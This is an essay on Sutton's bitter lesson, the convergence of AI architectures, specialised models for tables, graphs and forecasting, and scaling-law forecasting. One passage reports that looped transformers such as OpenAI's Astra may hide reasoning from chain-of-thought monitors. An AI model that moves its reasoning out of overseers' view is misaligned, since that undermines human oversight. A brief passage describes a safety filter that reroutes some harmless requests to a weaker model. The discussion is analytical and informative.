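*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) argues that scale is necessary but not sufficient, whereas many readers took the earlier essay to mean that scale is all you need. Data is one reason scale is not enough. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on only ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, a model with 307 million weights scored 76.5%, while one with 86 million scored 77.9%. The larger model scored higher only when they trained it on more pictures.

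Language models are limited by the supply of human writing. Ilya Sutskever, who co-created the 2012 image network, has compared pretraining data to fossil fuel. Dwarkesh Patel replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that using a non-renewable fuel did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

Board games avoid the limit because self-play produces new positions and the rules determine who won. Sutton now makes a similar distinction, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*. A checkmate, a valid proof or a successful program run shows a system which of its ideas are good, while a model that only imitates examples lacks such a check. Sutton therefore does not count language models as a triumph of his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) presents him as thinking that they are a dead end because they do not learn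 on the job. His objection to imitation applies only partly to reasoning models trained with rewards for correct answers, but these models still do not learn on the job.

Human knowledge can also move from the architecture into the training procedure, where it is less visible. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) adapted one network to more than 20 tasks. During training they flipped pictures left to right at random, which taught the network that a mirrored cat is still a cat. They turned the flipping off when the task was to identify which way an object was facing, because it would have made the labels wrong. The architecture stayed the same, but a person had to understand the task to decide whether to flip the pictures.

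In a newer example, from *When AI Designs AI* (2026), AI agents designed machine-learning methods with or without a set of human papers and code to consult. This material helped in 20 of 36 matched comparisons, hurt in 15 and made no difference in one, a split that chance could easily produce. But the agents relied mainly on what they had learned in pretraining, much of which is human knowledge in another form, so the result is not clear support for Sutton's lesson.

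### What convolution builds in

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that learning requires assumptions. Suppose a program has seen 1,000 pictures labelled "cat" or "not cat", and every way of labelling the remaining pictures is equally likely. Then the program will be right about half of the unseen pictures on average, whatever rule it uses, because for each labelling that makes its guess about a picture right, there is another that differs only on that picture and makes the guess wrong. Fishman and Hancox-Li take the theorem to mean that every learning algorithm is biased towards some solutions and can't handle new data without that bias. No architecture, then, can be best at every conceivable problem, and a "general" architecture is one that suits a wide range of the problems people actually have.

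Convolution is a strong preference of this kind. At each position (i, j) in a picture x, a filter computes

y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where a and b run over a small window. A 3-by-3 filter has nine weights, however large the picture is. A unit that could weigh every pixel of a 224-by-224 greyscale picture separately would need 50,176. The saving rests on the two assumptions behind the 2012 network, since the window covers only nearby pixels and the weights are the same everywhere.

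Assumptions like these reduce the number of examples a system needs, but may make it less accurate once data is plentiful. For example, a classifier with strong assumptions, trained on m million pictures, might have an error rate of 12 + 4/m per cent, and one with weak assumptions 10 + 12/m per cent. With one million pictures, the first does better, with 16% errors against 22%. They tie at four million, and at 100 million the second does better, with 10.1% against 12.0%. The 12 and the 10 are the error rates that would remain however much data was added. Sutton's argument depends on built-in knowledge raising this minimum error rate.

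The first vision transformers seemed to behave this way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared theirs with the convolutional network of Kolesnikov and colleagues, and many of the same researchers worked on both projects. The table gives the share of ImageNet pictures that each model classified correctly.

| Pictures used in pretraining | Vision transformer, basic fine-tuning | Vision transformer, refined fine-tuning | Convolutional network |
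|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 76.53% | not reported | 81.30% |
| 14 million | 85.15% | 85.30% | 85.39% |
| about 300 million | 87.12% | 87.76% | 87.54% |

The refined version used higher-resolution images and averaged the weights over several training steps. The convolutional network had also been fine-tuned on higher-resolution images, so the third column is the fairer comparison. The transformer trailed by almost five points with the smallest dataset and led by 0.2 points with the largest. It also took about a fifteenth of the computation to pretrain, although the training schedule may explain part of the difference. In a more controlled comparison, transformers needed a quarter to a half of the computation to reach the same accuracy.

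Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the largest collection, which changes the number of pictures but not their kind. With 9 million pictures, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed a similar amount of computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

The trained transformers had learned much of what convolution assumes. Squares close together had similar position vectors, and the pattern of similarity showed the rows and columns. Some attention steps in the early layers drew only on nearby squares. If a network learns the assumption from data, the assumption was mostly true, and building it in may not have raised the lowest achievable error by much.

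### Convolutional networks catch up

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, asked how much of the transformers' lead came from their training methods. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with a recipe close to the one used for vision transformers. They made 300 passes through the data instead of 90, used a newer rule for updating the weights, and altered the pictures, erasing a piece of some and blending others from two photographs. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the architecture.

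Liu and colleagues then copied design details one at a time from Swin, a transformer whose attention works within small windows, but left out attention itself. Using larger filters and removing most of the non-linear steps between layers both helped. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.1%, against 81.3% for a Swin model that needs the same computation per picture. Almost half of the six-point gain had come from training alone. They both chose their changes and reported the result using ImageNet scores, which may make ConvNeXt look slightly better than it is, but it also matched or beat Swin at finding and outlining objects.

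Better training had also helped the transformers. With newer recipes and only ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, plain vision transformers of three sizes scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%. ConvNeXt versions of matching size scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%. The largest of these transformers is the same size as the one that scored 76.5% in 2020, so the early transformers needed so much data largely because of how they were trained. Altering the training pictures also builds in assumptions, for instance that a dog with one corner erased is still a dog, so it probably restored some of the missing inductive bias.

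These experiments were fairly small, and many researchers still expected transformers to outperform convolutional networks on datasets as large as the web. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested that belief in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pretrained NFNets, a convolutional design from 2021, on about four billion labelled pictures and compared the best NFNet with published transformers. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks. Some of the training times are the team's estimates.

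| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours on TPU v4 | Core-hours on TPU v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

If convolution raises the floor, the effect is too small to see even with four billion pictures. Smith and colleagues say that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", since computation and data mattered most for any sensibly designed network. That is a fair reading of the lesson's general claim that learned features beat hand-written ones. But on that reading, the lesson doesn't explain why transformers in particular displaced convolutional networks. The last two columns suggest that hardware may be part of the explanation. The convolutional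 network needs the least computing time of the four on the newer chip, which its designers had optimised it for, but on the older chip it needs more than two transformers of about equal accuracy.

### Reuse, tools and chips

General systems succeed partly because they can be reused. Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained their largest network once and could then adapt it to each task with little computation, using a simple rule to choose the settings. With only five labelled pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it reached 72% accuracy. A system pretrained specifically for ImageNet did slightly better on the full data, at 88.4% against 87.5%, but its computationally heavy pretraining would have to be repeated for each new task. A company with fifty tasks may sensibly choose the general model even if it is a little worse at every one.

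The network that showed this was convolutional, so reuse is a reason to favour broad pretraining rather than any particular architecture. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer has its own advantage, since similar components can process several kinds of data. Specialised training can still help, even with reuse. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's lesson and expects that builders will need to know less and less about proteins to predict how they fold, but it argues that the system still benefits from concentrating on proteins.

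Shared tools also favour general architectures. Fishman and Hancox-Li count the easy exchange between fields that Karpathy described as a real benefit. The drawback is path dependence, in which earlier choices make later alternatives harder to pursue, whatever their merits. Software libraries such as PyTorch are built for neural networks, and researchers have spent years learning how to make these networks work. Anyone developing a different kind of learner starts without that software, experience or community of colleagues. Fishman and Hancox-Li think researchers could find out whether an alternative is better only by investing a similar amount in it.

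One example is metric learning, where programs learn to judge how similar two things are. A 2020 review found very little progress in over a decade after accounting for the newer methods' extra computation. This shows that researchers can mistake the effect of more computation for that of better ideas, but it doesn't show that a better idea was lost.

Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning by the end of the 1980s. But neural networks work largely by multiplying large tables of numbers, and ordinary processors, which handle instructions one after another, were badly suited to this. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, can do many such multiplications at once. In 2012 a Google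 team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker's history changes Sutton's first premise. One kind of computation became cheap fastest, and the methods that gained most were those that could be written as matrix multiplications, as attention can. A poor fit with the hardware can hold a method back, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues found when they tried a network that applies attention along rows and columns in turn. It required a reasonable number of arithmetic operations, but their implementation ran so slowly on TPUs that they couldn't test it extensively at large scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed around transformers may lead companies to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage step by step.

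The hardware lottery's long-run effect is harder to judge because, as Hooker admits, nobody can replay history with different chips. Neural networks are an awkward example for a strong version of the thesis, since they eventually succeeded after decades on unsuitable hardware. Unsuitable hardware clearly delays good ideas, but there is less evidence that it stops them permanently.

### What a win is evidence of

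Suppose someone argues that the transformer won in so many fields because it captures something general about learning, and that its future behaviour should therefore be easier to predict. The strength of this inference depends on how likely the win would have been anyway. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the win = odds before × P(win | captures something general) / P(win | does not).

Suppose an architecture with the special property would win nine times in ten. If an ordinary one would win only one time in twenty, a win multiplies the odds that the winner has the property by 18. If reuse, familiar tools and suitable chips would let an ordinary one win six times in ten, a win multiplies those odds by only 1.5. These figures are invented, but the results of Liu and colleagues and Smith and colleagues put image recognition nearer to the second case. Nobody in these experiments tested a rival on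 language, so the results don't settle the matter there.

A regularity that appears in competing architectures is better evidence. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the loss of convolutional networks fell in a straight line as computation increased, with both plotted on logarithmic scales. Other researchers had found the same for transformers trained on text. Convolutional networks don't use attention, so attention can't be the cause of the regularity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such regularities are beginning to form a theory, although people still find training methods largely by trial and error.

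They also observe that universal patterns have appeared more often as the field has converged on the same practices. Convergence may have made general laws easier to see, or researchers may be repeatedly measuring the same few designs. Experiments on very different architectures could distinguish between these explanations, but they become harder to run as fewer teams maintain the alternatives.

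## How uniform are AI systems in 2026?

The convergence has gone furthest in language models. Outsiders can check this most easily in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights and the network's layout. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka (2025) compared the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and remarked on how similar they still were. Models from both periods pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step, and predict the next token. Developers had mostly changed details, such as how the network marks a token's position and how attention stores keys and values.

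By December 2026, Raschka's online gallery of such designs held 138 models. According to Raschka's tally, *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 137 of them use attention in at least some layers. The exception, xLSTM 7B, is a small recurrent network, which carries forward a running memory of the text. Thirty-one of the 137 combine attention with recurrent layers. Raschka chose the models, and several are variants of one another, so these counts are only a rough guide to the field.

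### What varies between language models

The largest open models no longer use all their weights on every token. In a mixture-of-experts layer, many feed-forward networks, called experts, take the place of one. A small learned component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. In a common version, the output for a token with vector x is

y = FFN₀(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) · FFNᵢ(x),

where FFN₀ is an expert that always runs, the sum covers only the experts that the router picked, and gᵢ(x) is the strength it gives to each. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, picks 8 of 256 experts in such a layer and adds one that always runs. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights work on any one token, about 5.5%. An engineer can tell from the layout how many experts will run but not which ones, because the router learned its choices from data. Nor did anyone assign a subject to each expert,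 despite the name.

Developers vary attention mainly to reduce the computation and memory it needs. Full attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so a text of 100,000 tokens requires about 5 billion comparisons in each of a layer's parallel attention computations. The model also has to keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention, which 96 of the 138 models use in some form, saves memory by having several queries share a key and a value. Latent attention, used in 36 models, stores keys and values in compressed form. A sliding window reduces the number of comparisons by limiting them to nearby tokens. Five out of six layers in Google's Gemma 3 use a window of only 1,024 tokens, which would reduce the 5 billion comparisons to about 100 million. DeepSeek's sparse attention uses a small indexing network to select up to 2,048 earlier tokens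 from anywhere in the text.

Hybrid models go further and replace most of their attention layers. A linear-attention layer keeps a table of numbers, S, whose size stays the same however long the text is. In Gated DeltaNet, the version in Alibaba's Qwen models, each token changes the table as follows:

S_new = αS − β(αSk − v)kᵀ.

Here k and v are the token's key and value, with the key scaled to length one. The layer multiplies the old table S by a fading factor α and reads the entry for this key, which is now αSk. It then moves that entry a fraction β of the way towards v. The network computes new values of α and β for each token. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses many fading factors where Gated DeltaNet uses one, so it can keep some features longer than others. Mamba-2, which Nvidia uses in its Nemotron 3 models, also has a fixed-size memory.

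The computation in these layers grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. But a fixed-size table cannot keep every earlier token as a separate entry. As Raschka explains in *Hybrid attention*, developers therefore keep some attention layers, which can look up individual tokens. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* shows how much the mix of the two kinds of layer varies between models.

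| Model, with 2026 release | Weights | Weights used per token | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, November) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 | 24 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, October) | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 0 | 72 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 0 | 62, of which 46 use a sliding window |
| Ling 3.1 Flash (Ant Group, October) | 560 billion | 25 billion | 63 | 9 |
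| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia, October) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 40 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba, August) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 48 | 16 |

The autumn releases from Mistral and Meta show that hybrids did not spread everywhere in 2026, though early in the year it looked as if they might take over. Alibaba had tried the design in a side line, Qwen3-Next, and brought it into the main line with Qwen3.5 in February (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* described a research trend that seemed to be spreading everywhere at once. One reason for caution is a development team's report, cited in Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, that linear attention handled ordinary prompts well but was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Good comparisons are scarce. Ant Group reported that its hybrid Ling 2.5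 generated text 3.5 times as fast as Moonshot's Kimi K2, but the models also differ in much besides attention.

Models with the same layout may or may not share weights, and a diagram of their layers would not show which is the case. Soofi S, a German–English model, copies the architecture of Nemotron 3 Nano exactly, but its developers trained it themselves on their own mixture of data. Arete, from Nous Research, is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.8 27B, so it started with Qwen's weights.

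### What the closed laboratories disclose

Outsiders cannot draw up the same table for the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because these companies keep the weights private and publish little about architecture. When OpenAI was about to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public learned about a possible change in its design from a news outlet, The Information. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the outlet's report that part of Astra is a looped transformer.

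A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige 4.2, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, so it does the computation of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. GLM-5.4, a much larger model from November, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. It is unclear how much computing power looping saves. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, which equalised the computation per token, the number of weights and the memory for keys and values. In that comparison, looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given loss by about 7% to 18%.

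Safety researchers were alarmed because companies monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a loop inside the network leaves no such text. Several told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details later. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but twice as many ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. He also doubts that loops explain much of the difficulty in monitoring Astra. OpenAI's report on Astra found its written reasoning somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because the text was shorter and less informative, and better models often need fewer steps. Raschka's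 reading is plausible, but he cannot test it without the model's weights.

### Specialised designs outside language

Outside language, AI designs are much more varied. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and protein structures, and found that language models had not generally replaced specialised designs. He selected the papers by himself, which makes the selection hard to reproduce. He also compared language models with other systems, and some of the systems that beat language models are themselves transformers.

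No single architecture is best for making predictions from tables. Engineers have long used boosted decision trees for tasks such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The strongest general rival is TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a small table with some answers filled in, it predicts the missing ones without further training. TabPFN beat boosted trees on small datasets, and its successors handle up to 10,000 rows. In tests on 142 datasets, models of this kind did best on small and medium tables whose test rows resembled the training rows. In other cases, such as when the test rows came from a later period, trees and other neural networks did as well or better.

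Language models do well on tables mainly when there are only a handful of labelled rows, because they can use what they learned in training about subjects such as incomes or diseases. Stronger claims have not held up well. Tabula-8B's developers reported that their model, a language model fine-tuned on tables, beat both tree-based models and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers then gave the same base model general instruction training with no tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. They also found test data in Tabula-8B's training set.

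Specialised designs for graphs offer something that accuracy scores do not capture. A graph is a set of points with links between them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network updates the vector h_v of each point v using the points it is linked to:

h_v ← U(h_v, Σ M(h_u)),

where u runs over the neighbours of v, and U and M are small learned functions. A sum is the same in any order, so renumbering the points cannot change what the network computes about them, whatever its weights are. A language model reads the graph as text, in some particular order, and has no such guarantee. Rezaee describes an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues, who kept the graph, the task and the language model fixed and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy shifted by between 4.8 and 61.8 points, depending on the task. The models in that experiment are old by now and current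 ones may be far steadier, but an ordinary language model still lacks the guarantee. On this one point, a graph network is more predictable by design.

Tan and colleagues took three forecasting systems built around pretrained language models and removed the language model from each. Across 13 datasets, the versions without it were more accurate in most comparisons and took up to a thousand times less time to train and forecast. Shuffling the input sequence barely changed the original systems' forecasts, although order matters in a time series. These results apply to those three designs. The dedicated forecasting models that now do well include Chronos, a transformer trained on numbers, and TiRex, a recurrent network.

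Protein researchers combined the two approaches in another way. Models that read only a protein's amino acid sequence proved insufficient for some purposes, so SaProt added tokens that describe the protein's three-dimensional shape. Rezaee concludes that specialisation has moved to another part of the system more often than it has disappeared. In SaProt it moved into the vocabulary, which a comparison of the networks' layers would not show.

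### One model, several systems

Specialisation can also move into the software around the model. To use a desktop computer, for example, a model needs a program, often called a harness, that sends it a screenshot, carries out the click or keystroke the model predicts, and sends the next screenshot. Raschka notes that developers usually train a model with one main harness in mind, and that outside testers often substitute their own to compare models fairly. Some of these tests may therefore underestimate how well Astra performs in OpenAI's software. Because a score reflects both the model and the harness, a forecast based on it may not hold if the harness changes.

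Anthropic's recent releases show how differently two systems with the same weights can behave. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), software around Fable reroutes some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic tuned this filter cautiously, so it also catches some harmless requests, but it triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

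A security engineer with access to both products could thus ask them the same question and get answers from two different models. A tester who put chemistry questions to Fable might be measuring Opus 4.8 without intending to. Even someone who knew the weights perfectly would also need to know when the filter triggers to predict Fable's answer. The division continued in September, when Fable 5.1 went on general sale and Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November again describes a single underlying model.

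### Should AI become more specialised?

Some researchers think the field has put too much faith in general models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that because resources are limited, a system that uses all its capacity for one task should outperform one that divides the same capacity among many. Training on several tasks can help when they have something in common, but it can also do harm when learning one task changes the weights in ways that make the system worse at another. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, whose builders tailored both its training and its architecture to proteins.

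Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objected to the paper's related claim that human intelligence isn't general either. He argues that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper's reply is that no brain has unlimited amounts of these. This reply also limits the paper's own case. Finite resources spread over every conceivable task would leave almost nothing for each, but companies only need their models to do the tasks that people want done, and many of those overlap.

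The paper also argues that models which generate text token by token are brittle over long stretches. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the formula gives a 10,000-token answer about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a single wrong token spoils the result. The second assumption fails for reasoning models, because they can detect a mistake and try something else. In Raschka's example, a model looking for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21 tries 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The long proofs that OpenAI's models produced in 2026 would be practically impossible if the formula applied to those models.

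The recent record of general models is the strongest reply to the argument about resources. OpenAI's o3 beat a version of o1 that engineers had specialised for programming contests. Astra then improved on its predecessor in mathematics, programming and the use of ordinary desktop software at once. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles, it scored 99.9%, while its predecessor had scored 7.8%. None of these results comes from comparing a general model with a specialist built on the same budget, so they do not refute the argument. But they suggest that budgets are seldom equal in practice, because a company can spend far more on one model that serves many uses than on a specialist that serves one.

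The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The paper counts mixture-of-experts models as internally specialised, which would make most of the largest general models examples of its thesis. And a specialised model can have a general architecture, such as Antares 1B, which Raschka describes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. Cisco made it by further training a small general model from IBM for cybersecurity work.

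At the end of 2026, language models share a basic design of stacked layers, nearly always with some attention, that predicts one token after another. They differ in how they remember earlier text, in how much of the network runs for each token, and most of all in their data and weights. Specialised designs are still competitive for tables, graphs and forecasts, and sometimes better. Even two products with identical weights can behave differently because of the software around them. Outsiders cannot establish the layout, the training data or the exact filter rules of the most capable models.

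## Can a general model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

The companies that train large models know the models' layout and data, and they can accurately forecast one quantity, the model's loss, before training begins. A language model's loss on each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

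The best-known scaling law for the average of these losses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra loss from a network of limited size, and the third is from a limited amount of training. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the number of weights removes about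 21% of the second term, and doubling the number of training tokens removes about 18% of the third.

For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Such a model gives the right token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric mean over the text. Training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, took about the same amount of computation but used only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, which they called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula's prediction was a real forecast, because Chinchilla has over four times as many weights as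 the largest model used to fit the formula.

### How firm is the law?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitted constants needed correcting. They recovered the size, computation and loss of about 240 models from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, then repeated the fit.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | Besiroglu and colleagues |
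|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Loss for 70 billion weights, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best number of training tokens per weight | about 70 | about 20 |

DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate. The published and corrected formulas predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but imply very different amounts of training text. Luckily, DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20 tokens per weight, which its two other methods supported. The two formulas also have different values for E, so the formula is a better guide to the next model than to the lowest possible loss.

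DeepMind had also reported a very narrow range for the exponent that determines the split between weights and text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the graph again and got a range more than forty times as wide. The main recommendation, to increase weights and text in equal proportion, still held.

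In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the computation used in training. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that it grows as C^0.50. With 100 times the computation, a developer would use 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as much text under Kaplan's rule, but ten times as much of each under Hoffmann's. Developers followed Kaplan's rule for about two years and trained models that were too large for their data.

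Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the gap on how Kaplan's team scheduled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) instead attribute most of it to the table that holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this table out when counting weights, and many of its models were tiny. In a model with about 10 million other weights, the table makes up roughly half the total, so omitting it distorts the trend. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million weights and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the table and 0.74 when they didn't.

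*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and traced the gap to three causes: the computation in the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and settings not adjusted for each model's size. Neither team found that the learning-rate schedule mattered much. The original groups gave conflicting advice even though both had trained transformers to predict text.

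The choice of runs also affects a forecast. If every run in the fit uses the same number of tokens per weight, so that D = kN, the two penalties become A/N^α and (B/k^β)/N^β. When α and β are close together, as in the corrected fit, the two terms shrink at almost the same rate as N grows, and it is hard to tell from the total loss how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that the variance of the estimate of A then has a lower bound roughly proportional to 1/(α − β)², so halving the difference between the exponents roughly quadruples that bound.

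The formula is not settled either. *Skaling* (2026) combines Kaplan's version with DeepMind's. On one collection of training runs, the combined formula cut the error of the most distant extrapolations to about a sixth when fitted to a restricted set of runs, but made little difference to that error when fitted to the full set.

The best model size may also depend on the training text. For Gopher's computing budget, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contrasts DeepMind's figure of 40 billion weights for its own web text with 73 billion for C4, another web collection. Much of this gap probably comes from the faulty fit that produced the 40 billion figure, since DeepMind's other methods gave about 70 billion.

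### From loss to abilities

Customers want a model that can add up an invoice or pass an exam, but they cannot tell from a forecast of its loss whether it will be able to. Ganguli and colleagues give GPT-3's arithmetic as one example of an ability that appeared abruptly while loss fell smoothly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8% and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

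A smooth loss curve can hide a jump in ability on one task because any one task is a tiny part of the text. Suppose three-digit sums account for one token in a million, and a model's loss on them falls from 5 to 0, which would be complete mastery. The average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that appear only in larger models. They argue that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results. They also note that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since better data can make it appear in a smaller model.

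When given a single example, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that could also read text from right to left. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, at a size of 540 billion weights. GPT-3's developers had misjudged what a larger version could do, although they knew its architecture as well as anyone.

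### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that researchers create many of these jumps by the way they score answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, which happens with probability pⁿ. The expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

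| Chance of getting each token right | Exact answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model family that improves steadily from row to row would seem to gain the ability suddenly if researchers looked only at the middle column.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability came from how it was measured. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact answers, the jump became a steady improvement. The original tests also had too few questions to register rare successes, and on a larger test even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The team also produced apparent emergence in image networks,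 including convolutional ones, by choosing a strict enough scoring method, so the effect isn't limited to transformers.

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explained the jumps, and thought it an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, because the score on a question changes only when the right option becomes more probable than the others, however long its probability has been rising.

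The better objections come from later experiments. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 transformers, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same data. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two exam collections and two sets of maths problems), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, improvement still began at that loss when Du and colleagues used two continuous scores, one of which was the probability given to the right answer.

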